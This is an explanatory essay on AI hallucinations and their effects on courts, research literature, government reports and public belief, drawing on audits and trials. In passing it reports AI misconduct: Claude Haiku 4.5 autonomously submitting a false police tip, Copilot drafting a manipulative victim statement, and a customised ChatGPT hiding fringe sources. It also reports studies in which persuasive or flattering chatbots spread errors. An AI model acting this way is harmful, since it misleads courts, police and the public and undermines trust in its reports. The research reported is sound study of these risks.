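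Even if models invent fewer cases, they may not make fewer errors. Nadia Hicks describes tests in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points the client didn't need to give up, or relied on decisions that a court had set aside. A model may also cite a real case for a claim the case doesn't support. A lookup tool will catch an invented case in seconds, but it can't catch any of these other errors.

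Invented evidence may be harder still to catch. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that the state's highest court fined a lawyer after ChatGPT made up police testimony in a murder appeal. In an English assault case, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother and asked for the "most tear-jerking" victim statement, one that would bring the highest sentence. Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026) says the Court of Appeal let the four-year sentence stand but told police never to prepare a statement this way. A court can compare testimony with a transcript, but it has no comparable way to check whether a well-written paragraph about grief matches what the mother felt.

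Some courts have changed their rules in response. One American state now requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

### Research papers

Unlike a court filing, a journal article has no opposing party to check its citations. Reviewers usually concentrate on the methods and results, and few of them look up every reference. But researchers can audit millions of references, because whether a cited paper exists is a yes-or-no question.

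The largest audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covered 111 million references from four archives. arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN hold preprints, which are papers posted before peer review, and PubMed Central holds published biomedical articles. The researchers searched scholarly databases for each title. Some real works never turn up because the title is garbled or no database lists them, so the researchers used the share of unmatched references before chatbots became common as a baseline and counted only the excess as hallucinated.

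By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.21 per cent of references on bioRxiv, 0.27 per cent in PubMed Central, 0.39 per cent on arXiv and 1.91 per cent on SSRN, which covers the social sciences and law. The researchers estimate that the four archives gained 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025.

The baseline accounts for the mistakes that reference lists have always contained. The researchers also searched just as hard for references in papers from 2020 as in papers from 2025, so the rise can't be explained by people now looking harder. The method can't rule out every other cause, such as databases that are slow to list the newest publications. However, the excess was larger in fields and papers whose wording showed more signs of AI use, as one would expect if language models were the main cause.

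A second audit identified individual fabrications. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues checked 97.1 million references in biomedical papers and found 4,046 that matched no publication, in 2,810 papers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives the trend:

| Period | Papers with at least one fabricated reference |
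|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

Both audits found a steep rise, but their totals differ widely. Zhao and colleagues estimated about 8,140 hallucinated references in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone, twice what Topaz's team found there in more than three years. This must be partly because Topaz's team counted a reference only after it had failed a series of checks, whereas Zhao and colleagues estimated an excess without deciding which references were fake. Topaz's stricter method had a precision of 91 per cent, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), so a few hundred of the 4,046 references his team counted may be real.

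Software that looks for fabricated references can greatly overstate how many there are. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17 per cent of the references in a set of survey papers about AI were fabricated. A later check for the same study, using the source files of 50 such papers, found a rate of about 0.14 per cent. Nearly all the supposed fabrications came from the way the software extracted and classified the references. Any startling percentage of fake references needs this kind of check before anyone relies on it.

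Conferences have few enough papers that people can check each suspect reference by hand. The detection company GPTZero scanned 4,841 of the papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Its software flagged references it couldn't find on the web or in databases, and its staff then examined them. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses the 100 invented references they found, which were in 53 papers, or about 1 per cent of those scanned. Three to five reviewers had read each paper. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found nearly 300 papers with such references at three language-technology conferences over two years, half of them at the most recent meeting, EMNLP 2025.

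*Testing Our Foundations* (2026) applied the same approach to computing education research. It confirmed only 30 of 464 suspect references as fabricated, but the number confirmed at the field's main symposium rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. One of the 30 gave a real paper's title and venue but listed entirely the wrong authors, all well known in the field. An audit that searches only for titles, as Zhao and colleagues' did, would count that reference as genuine.

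Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that wholly invented references are among the easier hallucinations to detect. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), a program given only the text of a reference could usually distinguish invented references from real ones, scoring 88 on a scale where 50 is chance. The main clue was that invented references listed fewer authors.

Most non-existent references still get past moderators and peer reviewers. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79 per cent of those in papers submitted to arXiv pass its moderators, who don't systematically check reference lists. They also compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with their published versions and found that 85 per cent of the hallucinated references were still there after peer review. Topaz told ThePrint that journals hadn't corrected 98.4 per cent of the published papers his team flagged. Retraction Watch found that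 an editorial by the editors of a higher-education journal also cited papers whose supposed authors hadn't written them.

arXiv has gone further than most. It had introduced its first sanctions for AI-related errors by the time Topaz's audit appeared in May 2026, according to The Decoder. In October it also limited each submitter to two papers a month, as a stopgap while AI drives up the number of submissions. The limit might reduce the number of careless papers, but it doesn't make anyone check the references in the two that remain.

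The harm an invented reference does depends on what it supports. In many papers, the claim it supports is true and a real source could have been cited instead. Zhao and colleagues found that most affected papers contain only a small proportion of such references, so the results of those papers may be sound. But Topaz described a paper in which 18 of 30 references were fake. A doctor or clinical guideline writer who relied on it would have no way of knowing that the evidence didn't exist, Topaz said in a statement quoted by HealthDay, and other papers were already citing some of the fabricated references.

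### A paper that nobody wrote

In December 2025 Ben Williamson, who studies education at the University of Edinburgh and edits an academic journal, received a manuscript that cited his article "Education governance and datafication" in the *European Educational Research Journal*, with a year, volume and page numbers. Williamson had published in that journal and often wrote about the article's subjects, but he had never written the article. He recounts in *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (2026) that a web search turned up the same title with a different year and journal, and with a real colleague, Nelli Piattoeva, as co-author, though they hadn't written that version either. The University of Edinburgh's *AI is Inventing Academic Articles* (2026) reports that the phantom article had acquired a "life of its own", and Williamson found further citations of it through Google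 Scholar.

Google Scholar can make a nonexistent paper look real because it lists works that other papers cite, even when it has not found the works themselves. According to Information Matters, a researcher who searches for the title may take the listing as proof that the paper exists. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries that have citations but no publication behind them.

Two people who ask a chatbot about the same subject may get the same invented reference. A later study of Williamson's phantom reference, summarised in Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?*, concluded that such inventions are predictable combinations of real authors, journals, dates and keywords. When two authors cite the same paper without having seen each other's work, that is normally good evidence that the paper exists,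 but if both citations came from chatbots, the match would show only that the authors had used similar programs.

Authors copied references they hadn't looked up long before chatbots existed. Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, discusses a non-existent paper with 43 citations in Google Scholar and stresses that such references are older than language models. *GhostCite* (2026) traced an incorrect reference from one leading paper into several later ones whose authors had copied it. It also shows how hard it can be to prove that a paper doesn't exist. A 2024 computer-security paper cites an article on detecting tampered hardware that appears only in Google Scholar's citation records, and the investigators couldn't rule out that the article was an internal document. Language models have added another source of references to non-existent papers, which no longer have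 to begin with a typing error or a lost manuscript.

### Government, business and the police

Outside courts and universities, readers often have no index to check a document against. In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte wrote a report for the Australian government about the system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney academic, noticed that it cited works that didn't exist, the Associated Press reported that October. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, disclosed that it had used a language model, and agreed to repay part of its fee.

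The government said that the recommendations hadn't changed, which may well have been reasonable if they rested on other evidence. But in that case the recommendations hadn't depended on the references, and readers of the first version couldn't tell which references the argument did depend on. Rudge caught the error because he knew the field, and a less specialised reader would probably have missed it. The publicity didn't end the problem among consultancies. Hale (2026), in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of*, describes a similar failure the following June at KPMG, one of Deloitte's main competitors.

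News sites can add invented material to the public record without any client or reviewer to object. In June 2026 Techdirt listed five nonexistent people whom a site called News-USA Today had quoted over two months as experts from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group.

In all these cases a person published the text. In July 2026, however, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders with no person in between. Anthropic found the case while reviewing its models' behaviour in tests and internal use, and Fortune reported it in October in "After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip". By Hannigan and colleagues' definition the tip wasn't botshit, because no human had used it. It did little damage, since the site's operators had marked it as spam. Police are used to false tips and have ways of dealing with them,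 while most readers of a consultant's report aren't prepared for false claims. But the spam filter was the only safeguard for the two months Anthropic took to detect and report the incident, a delay that the police called "unacceptable".

### Machine text as a source for machines

Chatbots that search the web can pick up false text within days of its publication, and they also pick up text written for them to find. The AI Downside's *Perplexity Cites Its Sources. Two Audits Say the Sources Don't Check Out* (2026) reports on a network of three linked websites that had generated 215,128 pages recommending the "best software". The network became the third-largest source of evidence for product recommendations by Perplexity, an AI search service. The pages may not all be false, but a reader who sees a recommendation with a link beside it will probably assume that somebody has tried the product.

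False machine text can also spread more slowly, when later models are trained on it. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* on an effect they called model collapse. They trained a language model on the output of an earlier one, trained a third on the output of the second, and so on. The later models lost the less common content of the original text and eventually produced repetitive nonsense.

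Sampling explains much of it. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 mentions a certain fact, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly generates 1,000 sentences to train its successor. The chance that none of them mentions the fact is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent. If that happens, the successor can't learn the fact, and neither can any model trained only on the successor's output.

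Later work found that the harm from training on machine text depends heavily on what happens to the old data. Shumailov's team had mostly replaced the original text with machine text at each step, and many people took the result to mean that AI text on the web would ruin future models. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept the original text and added machine text to it, which is closer to how the web grows, and the models didn't collapse. For a simple statistical model, they proved that the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if new data replace the old, but never exceeds about 1.6 times its starting value if the data accumulate. Other theorists have since shown that even a small fixed share of machine text can limit how much a model gains from more data. That leaves some reason for worry, but the large improvement in factual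 recall during 2026 is hard to reconcile with a general collapse.

Zhao and colleagues have the narrower concern that new models will learn particular hallucinations from the papers they train on, which could happen without any collapse. Models are least reliable on facts that appear once in their training text, and most real papers get few citations. The title of a nonexistent paper that dozens of authors have cited may therefore be easier for a model to learn than the title of an obscure real paper.

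## Effects on what the public believes

Many people now see machine-written answers when they follow the news or look up how to vote, whereas few read court filings or the reference lists of biomedical papers. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) reports that in the United States about 10 per cent of people get news from chatbots and 60 per cent read AI-generated summaries of search results. If one of these answers gives the wrong voting deadline, thousands of people may read it.

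### What a shared grasp of the truth requires

A public has a shared grasp of the truth if its members hold mostly accurate beliefs, have common ground, and have working ways to settle disputes. Common ground consists of the facts that people accept and know that the others accept too.

An election needs all three. Voters need accurate beliefs about when and how to vote. For the losers to accept defeat, each side also needs to know that the other accepts the same count. And when someone alleges fraud, there must be courts, recounts or reporters whose findings both sides will take seriously.

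A town can have accurate beliefs, common ground or a way to settle disputes without having the other two. Its people may each know that a rumour about the polling station is false but suppose that their neighbours believe it. Their beliefs about the polling station are then accurate, but they lack common ground. If they have all read the same wrong closing time, they agree, but some of them will miss the vote. Tests of chatbots mostly measure accuracy, so they provide much less evidence about common ground or how people settle disputes.

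### The argument from shared mistakes

The main argument that chatbots damage this shared grasp has four steps:

1. Many people get their facts from a few language models.
2. Those models tend to make the same mistakes.
3. People seldom contest what the models tell them.
4. When the models are wrong, many people will therefore hold the same false belief, and few will be able to correct them.

The argument holds even if the models are more accurate than the sources they replace. Suppose 101 people answer a yes-or-no question, each working alone and each with a 90 per cent chance of being right. Usually about 10 will be wrong, but the chance that 51 or more are wrong is about one in a trillion trillion. Now suppose that they all repeat the answer of a single source that is right 95 per cent of the time. Each person is more likely to be right than before, but the majority is now wrong one time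 in 20, because whenever the source is wrong, everyone is.

The table adds two cases between these extremes.

| How the 101 people answer | Average person's chance of being right | Chance that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All work alone (90% accurate) | 90% | about 1 in a trillion trillion |
| 40 follow one source (95%), 61 work alone (90%) | 92% | about 1 in 500 |
| Three similar-sized groups follow three sources (95% each) with independent errors | 95% | about 1 in 140 |
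| All follow one source (95%) | 95% | 1 in 20 |

A shared source does the majority little harm when most people don't depend on it, but the danger rises steeply once about half do. Having several sources also helps if they make different mistakes, but three sources that always err together are no better than one.

Sharing a source also makes errors harder to notice. When people have worked alone, someone with the wrong answer who asks a neighbour will hear the right one nine times in ten, but a neighbour who has followed the same source will confirm the mistake.

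People have never formed their beliefs independently, because they read the same newspapers and watch the same broadcasts. The question is whether chatbots make their errors more alike than these sources already did. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, surveyed 2,499 people just after the British general election of July 2024. In the preceding weeks, 54 per cent of them had got political information from television and 9 per cent from chatbots.

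### How well the premises hold

Most people still don't get their news mainly from chatbots, but more people are using them for it. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 10 per cent of respondents used chatbots for news, up from 7 per cent a year earlier, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). People who never open a chatbot may also read AI-written text in the news. Marchal and colleagues cite an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9 per cent of American news articles.

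There is good evidence that models share some of their mistakes. De la Fuente and colleagues at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies disinformation, asked six models about voting rules in ten American states. In 2026, Arizona voters whose signature on a mail ballot didn't match the one on file had five calendar days after the election to fix the problem, but five of the six models gave the old limit of five business days. In November, that would have put the deadline on the 10th instead of the 8th, and a voter who relied on it could have lost their vote. Every model also wrongly said, in English or in Spanish, that Pennsylvania officials could reject a mail ballot just because the date on the envelope was missing or wrong, although a court had ruled otherwise in 2025.

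In other states, some models did much better than others. The best model answered 83 per cent of the Ohio questions accurately and completely, and the worst 30 per cent. De la Fuente and colleagues suggest that the Ohio results reflect differences in the models' abilities, while in Arizona current information was hard for any model to find. If they are right, shared errors are most likely where the web is out of date, and better models may still make them.

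The same model may also give different people different answers. Utah asks mail voters for four digits from an identity document but will still count a ballot without them if the signature matches. When asked directly about this rule, the models mentioned the signature check in 10 of 12 answers. When asked three broader questions about voting by mail, they mentioned the digits in only 9 of 36 answers, and only 4 of those explained the signature check. This variation makes it less likely that everyone will be wrong at once, but it can reduce common ground because two neighbours may each become sure of a different rule.

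The claim that people seldom contest the answers is harder to test. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, point out that a decision by a court or a medical body has named authors and a procedure that others can challenge. A chatbot's answer usually has neither, and people often treat it as final instead of as one opinion to weigh. The answer is also private, so other people who know better don't see it and can't object, as they could to a false newspaper report.

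A company that learns of a mistake can correct the answer for all later users. When the American broadcaster NPR tested search products in 2026, Microsoft stopped showing AI summaries for the failed queries NPR sent it. Such a correction doesn't reach people who have already read the wrong answer, and it depends on someone noticing and reporting the error.

### Careless speech

In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell of the Oxford Internet Institute introduced the term "careless speech" for answers that are plausible, helpful and confident but contain factual inaccuracies, misleading references or biased information. They argue that many such small untruths will gradually make knowledge worse and more uniform, with risks for science, education and the shared truths of a democratic society. Unlike disinformation,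 careless speech requires no intent to mislead. Their concern is its effect on the audience, whereas Frankfurt called bullshit a greater enemy of the truth than lies because of its effect on the speaker.

The law deals badly with harm spread thinly across many people. Someone defamed by a newspaper can sue, but if a million people each get a slightly wrong idea of how a benefit works, hardly any of them will have lost enough to go to court, and most will never find out they were misinformed.

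Wachter and colleagues looked for an existing duty to tell the truth in European human rights law and in EU rules on AI, online platforms and product liability, but found only limited duties that apply to particular sectors. They propose a legal duty for providers of language models, based partly on the obligations of scientists, teachers, archives and libraries. They also draw on a German case about Google's autocomplete, which had suggested "Scientology" and "fraud" alongside a businessman's name. In 2013 Germany's highest civil court held that Google could be liable for such suggestions once it knew they violated someone's rights, even though software had generated them.

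A provider could meet a duty never to state a falsehood only by making its models decline a great many questions. A workable duty would have to cover how providers build and test their models and respond to errors. It would also raise the question of who decides what is true. Wachter and colleagues want providers to align their models with truth through open, democratic processes. A recent audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, shows why that condition matters. Seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk false claims that favoured China 53 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for ten Western ones. In *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, Lin and Blachez (2026) attribute the gap mainly to the Chinese chatbots' frequent refusals to discuss subjects that Beijing considers sensitive.

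### Audits of news, election and civic answers

The case for such a duty depends partly on how often chatbots mislead people about public affairs. Published failure rates range from 1 to 90 per cent, largely because auditors ask different kinds of questions and define failure differently.

De la Fuente and colleagues collected 2,400 answers in June 2026. For each state they wrote 15 ordinary questions about voting and 5 leading questions that contained a false or misleading claim. They asked each model every question once in English and once in Spanish. Seven analysts compared the answers to the ordinary questions with answers the team had compiled from official sources. A language model graded the answers to the leading questions, and analysts checked 5 per cent of those grades.

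*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports the latest large test by the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news in 14 languages. The company NewsGuard tests whether 11 chatbots repeat ten false claims that are spreading online. Its most recent published rate is for January, in the *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). Another company, Forum AI, asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news and graded the answers with language models that it had calibrated against experts (*Introducing NewsBench*).

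| Audit | What counted as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| De la Fuente and colleagues, ordinary questions in English | Incomplete, outdated or inaccurate | 29% |
| The same answers | Outdated or inaccurate | 12% |
| De la Fuente and colleagues, leading questions in English | Affirming the false or misleading claim | 1% |
| Forum AI | At least one factual error | about 30% |
| NewsGuard | Repeating a false claim | over 28% |
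| EBU | Any significant issue | 45% |
| The same answers | A major problem with accuracy | 20% |

The results on election questions suggest that chatbots are better at rejecting a famous falsehood than at explaining a routine rule. The models refuted 91 per cent of the leading questions in English, and they did best on specific claims about past election fraud. Reporters and fact-checkers had already covered those claims at length, so the models had many corrections to draw on. They did worse on vaguer worries such as "ballot harvesting", the collection of other people's ballots. When a leading question raised ballot harvesting in North Carolina, only one of the six models refuted it in both English and Spanish.

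Spanish speakers got worse answers to the ordinary questions. In Spanish, 55 per cent of the answers were accurate and complete, compared with 71 per cent in English. Most of the difference came from omissions. For example, a voter might learn that a state requires identification but not that someone without it can cast a provisional ballot.

These rates don't describe every election answer. De la Fuente and colleagues chose states with recent changes or disputes, where models are most likely to go wrong, and they mostly reached the models through developers' interfaces instead of the apps that voters use. They also asked single questions, and in a longer conversation a model may give in to a user who pushes back. Accuracy also varied considerably by product, with GPT-5.5 giving accurate and complete answers to 89 per cent of the ordinary English questions and Meta's Muse Spark to 61 per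 cent.

The EBU's figure of 45 per cent is a poor guide to current models, although Advanced Television was still citing it in July 2026. The figure also counts poor sourcing, which affected 31 per cent of answers and doesn't always mean that the answer was false. Gemini had significant issues in 76 per cent of its answers, largely because of its sourcing, according to the EBU's summary (2025). Results were already improving when the report came out. The share of answers with significant issues fell from 51 per cent in a BBC study of February 2025 to 37 per cent in the later round, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

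NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported a rise from 18 per cent in August 2024 to 35 per cent in August 2025. The rate had fallen by January 2026. Each round tests only ten claims, so some of the movement may come from the choice of claims. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* explains that the company tests claims in the month in which they are spreading, before many corrections exist. Its figures therefore estimate how chatbots handle fresh rumours, and they would greatly overstate the error rate for everyday questions.

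A broad definition of failure can produce an alarming headline. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90 per cent of answers about elections in Forum AI's study failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but fewer than 36 per cent contained a factual error. The share of answers with errors ranged from about 9 per cent for ChatGPT to 43 per cent for xAI's Grok.

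British results are similarly mixed. The fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks, on subjects including voter identification and support for asylum seekers, and scored the answers for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers were reliable and that no model repeated the central falsehood in the more sensitive civic questions. But some answers presented old rules as current, and several gave a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied in all four nations. The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit, built a much larger test from more than 22,000 question-and-answer pairs about government services. The ODI expects models to keep improving, but warns that trust in them is undermined by high variance and "long tails",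 the few very bad answers that a good average can hide.

In a separate analysis in August, Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online. Several models gave misinformation on subjects including AI-generated images, wars and royal fall-outs. Some gave false answers even after Full Fact had published articles on the claims, so a public correction doesn't automatically reach people who rely on chatbots.

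### From wrong answers to false beliefs

None of these audits measured what anyone believed. An error in an answer changes what people believe only if they ask the question, read the answer, accept it, and would otherwise have believed something more accurate.

Suppose 100 voters ask a chatbot about a deadline and 12 of them get a misleading answer. If four of the 12 then check the official website, eight end up with a false belief. Whether the chatbot did any harm depends on what the 100 would have done without it. If they would all have gone straight to the official website, the chatbot has misled eight people. But if 15 of them would have got the wrong date from an outdated page or a friend's memory of the last election, the group is better informed with the chatbot, because eight people are wrong instead of 15.

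NPR and NewsGuard tested chatbots and search engines on the same falsehoods. They wrote 30 questions based on 15 false stories that China, Iran and Russia had promoted since December 2025. For example, they asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. On average, six chatbots with web access debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). NPR also counted how often chatbots and search engines failed to challenge a story at all, and found that chatbots failed less often. A search engine failed if the only relevant links on its first page repeated the falsehood.

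AI summaries at the top of search results failed more often than the links beneath them. This is worrying because many more people read such summaries than use chatbots for news. Google's summaries debunked false stories most of the time, while Microsoft Bing's usually didn't. Google objected that people rarely ask questions like those tested, which is fair, but they are likely to ask them when a false story is spreading.

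The experiment also allows a rough comparison with social media, where all 15 stories had spread. Someone who came across a story there saw the false claim itself, perhaps without a correction, while someone who asked a chatbot about it would usually have learned that it was false. But chatbots can also draw on social media. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked Meta's Muse Spark about contested election claims, 20 per cent of the sources it cited were on social media, nearly all of them on Facebook and Instagram, which Meta also owns.

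### Trials that measured beliefs

Luettgau and colleagues asked 1,147 people in the United Kingdom how much they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Participants then researched two of the four topics, using either a search engine or one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral), and rated the statements again.

Doing research increased people's belief in the true statements and reduced their belief in the false ones, with almost equal effects in the chatbot and search groups. On the researchers' scale, research had an effect of 0.26, and the difference between chatbots and search was 0.02, with a plausible range from −0.09 to 0.13. Because that range includes zero, the trial found no clear difference. But the range also extends beyond what the researchers had decided in advance to treat as negligible, so a small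 difference in either direction remains possible. Trust in institutions, experts and the media changed in much the same way in both groups. People who used chatbots finished 6 to 10 per cent sooner.

This study is better evidence about public knowledge than a count of wrong answers, because it includes how people used the answers. The chatbots were older and had no web search, so current ones may do better. But the topics were major issues that the training text covers extensively. Participants might have learned less about a local voting rule that had changed the previous month.

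Chatbots can change firmly held beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that persuaded them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence in a short conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and judged 99.2 per cent of them true and none false.

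The philosopher Dan Williams argues that chatbots spread expert opinion, which would make them very different from social media. This is plausible. A social media post gains readers by attracting attention, whether or not experts agree with it. Experts wrote much of the technical material a model learns from, and its developer loses customers if its answers are useless. The model will also patiently explain the expert view to someone who would never read a textbook. If people on opposite sides of politics get the same accurate answer from the same model, they could even come to agree on more.

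Some questions have no expert answer for a model to spread. In 2023 a school district in Iowa used ChatGPT to decide which library books contained "sex acts", after a new law prohibited books that depicted them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe this as letting a model settle the meaning of a term that people could reasonably interpret differently. Arguing over the meaning may take a community longer, but it is one of the ways a community settles disputes.

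The answers people get also depend on the language they use. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports that eleven AI tools repeated false claims favouring China in 33 per cent of answers to Mandarin prompts and 24 per cent of answers to English ones. Lin and Blachez attribute the difference to what the media in each language contain. A model that repeats what is in its sources will pass on expert opinion only where experts and independent reporters can publish. This is also a reason to worry if chatbots draw readers away from the news organisations whose fact-checks help chatbots answer accurately.

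### Persuasion and chatbots with fringe sources

The results for conspiracy theories also show that a model can persuade, and whoever controls it can choose what it argues for. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 models argue for political positions with nearly 77,000 people in the United Kingdom. Post-training for persuasiveness made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27 per cent more so. The most effective instruction was to give people a lot of facts and evidence. The researchers also checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the methods that increased persuasiveness systematically reduced accuracy.

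The false claims weren't necessarily what persuaded people. A model that has to produce many facts in support of one side may run out of true ones, and readers who can't tell the difference may respond to the quantity. Still, the finding makes the conspiracy study less reassuring, since the model in that study had good evidence on its side. In a 2026 follow-up, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to argue either for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. GPT-4o raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it. Telling it to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote the theories, so the truth does seem to have some advantage when a model has to be accurate.

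Luettgau and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this. In a second trial, with 1,711 people, they told GPT-4o to be persuasive or to support whatever the user already believed, and neither instruction changed how much users learned. But they had told the persuasive version to take a side at random, so shifts in opposite directions could have cancelled out in the average. Their participants were also researching a topic, while Hackenburg's models were used only to change people's minds. Together, the trials suggest that ordinary research with a chatbot does little harm on average, and that a chatbot built to persuade can do more.

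Someone can try to mislead people with a chatbot without training the model. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) made two altered versions of ChatGPT using a feature that lets customers add their own documents and instructions. They gave each version ten papers from viXra, an online archive of alternative physics. One set was about gravitational waves and the other was about the fine-structure constant, a number that sets the strength of electromagnetism and that no accepted theory explains. They told the chatbots to treat the papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream science, and not to give references that would lead back to viXra. Choosing the papers took about ten hours for each subject.

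Two physicists then marked the answers out of ten. When asked whether a closed mathematical expression could represent the fine-structure constant, the altered version answered that there were several, and both physicists gave it 0. The ordinary version of the same model, GPT-5.1, answered that no valid expression existed, and they gave it 7 and 8. Across the questions about the constant, the ordinary version scored between 6 and 10, and the altered version never scored above 1.

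Collins and colleagues think the fluent, detailed answers would convince non-specialists, but they didn't test this. Their study therefore shows how easily someone can make a chatbot unreliable, but it doesn't measure an effect on belief. The ordinary model's marks partly support Williams. Collins is the sociologist from whom Magnus adapted the demand for a reason to trust chatbots. Although he is a critic of chatbots, he and his co-authors accept that models usually reflect mainstream science, because it dominates online material on technical subjects.

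Fringe physics was already easy to find with a search engine or on social media. But a search result shows that a paper comes from viXra, and a post has an author and perhaps replies from people who disagree. The altered chatbot hid the origin of its claims and stated them in the same tone as the ordinary one. To mislead many people this way, someone would have to get them to use the altered version, because the ordinary one would have given them the mainstream answer.

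## How users can check an answer

People can usually check a chatbot's answer on the same screen, but they first have to decide that it needs checking. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) studied how people make that decision. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and showed them a chatbot's answer to each, with working links. Three of the answers were wrong. Every page had a button that opened a Google search for the question, and participants could use any other source. With their consent, a browser extension logged the pages they visited.

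### Who checks

Of the 199 participants, 82 opened at least one non-AI web page for each of the six questions, and 63 never opened one. Only 13 per cent used no other source and sent the chatbot no follow-up message.

People seem to have checked the chatbot's answers mostly out of habit, since they were about as likely to open an ordinary web page when it was right as when it was wrong. Those who generally trusted chatbots looked elsewhere less often and were more likely to ask the same chatbot further questions. Those who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot rejected more of its answers, both right and wrong.

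People probably check less in everyday life than the participants did, because the participants earned a small bonus for each question and had a search button in front of them. Most people who started the survey dropped out when they learned about the browser extension, so those who stayed may not be typical.

In a study by Yazan and colleagues, participants who used a "warm" chatbot, which began with "Amazing question!" and used emojis, agreed with its wrong answers more often than those who used a neutral version. The researchers found no statistically clear effect on agreement with right answers, and they conclude that warmth nudges people to trust a chatbot when they are uncertain. But the estimated effect was almost as large for right answers as for wrong ones (0.66 and 0.72 on the same scale), so warmth may make people agree more whether the answer is right or wrong.

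People who consulted other AI sources, such as a second chatbot or Google's AI summaries, got more answers right. But a given person did no better on questions where they used more of these sources than usual, so the difference may come from the kind of person who uses several AI tools rather than from the tools themselves. The link also wasn't statistically clear for the questions the chatbot got wrong, which is where a second opinion matters most.

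The number of ordinary web pages that people visited didn't predict their accuracy. This doesn't show that web search is useless, partly because Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which sources conflict. They used the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. One question was which South American country has the greatest plant biodiversity after Brazil. The right answer was Colombia, and the chatbot's wrong answer was Venezuela, which Wikipedia's list of megadiverse countries also ranked above Colombia.

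The number of pages someone opens is also a poor measure of how well they checked. A person who finds a clear answer at once may open one page, while a confused person may open ten. The extension didn't record what the pages contained or how people read them. Yazan and colleagues suspect that many participants started from the chatbot's answer and stopped at the first page that agreed with it. If so, those participants needed to search differently, for example by looking for evidence for another option.

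### Which claims to check

Nobody can check everything. Yazan and colleagues cite an estimate that 88 per cent of the messages in information-seeking conversations contain a claim worth checking. A user with limited time should check a claim if

p × L > c

where p is the chance that the claim is wrong, L is the cost of acting on it if it is wrong, and c is the cost of the check.

Suppose the manager of a small charity asks a chatbot about a grant, and it gives the closing date, the maximum award and the occupation of the fund's founder. Checking each fact takes two minutes, which costs £1 if the manager's time is worth £30 an hour.

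| Claim | Chance it is wrong | Cost if it is wrong | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing date | 5% | £2,000 (the charity misses the grant) | £100 |
| Maximum award | 5% | £60 (two hours spent redoing the budget) | £3 |
| Founder's trade | 15% | £5 (a small embarrassment in the covering letter) | £0.75 |

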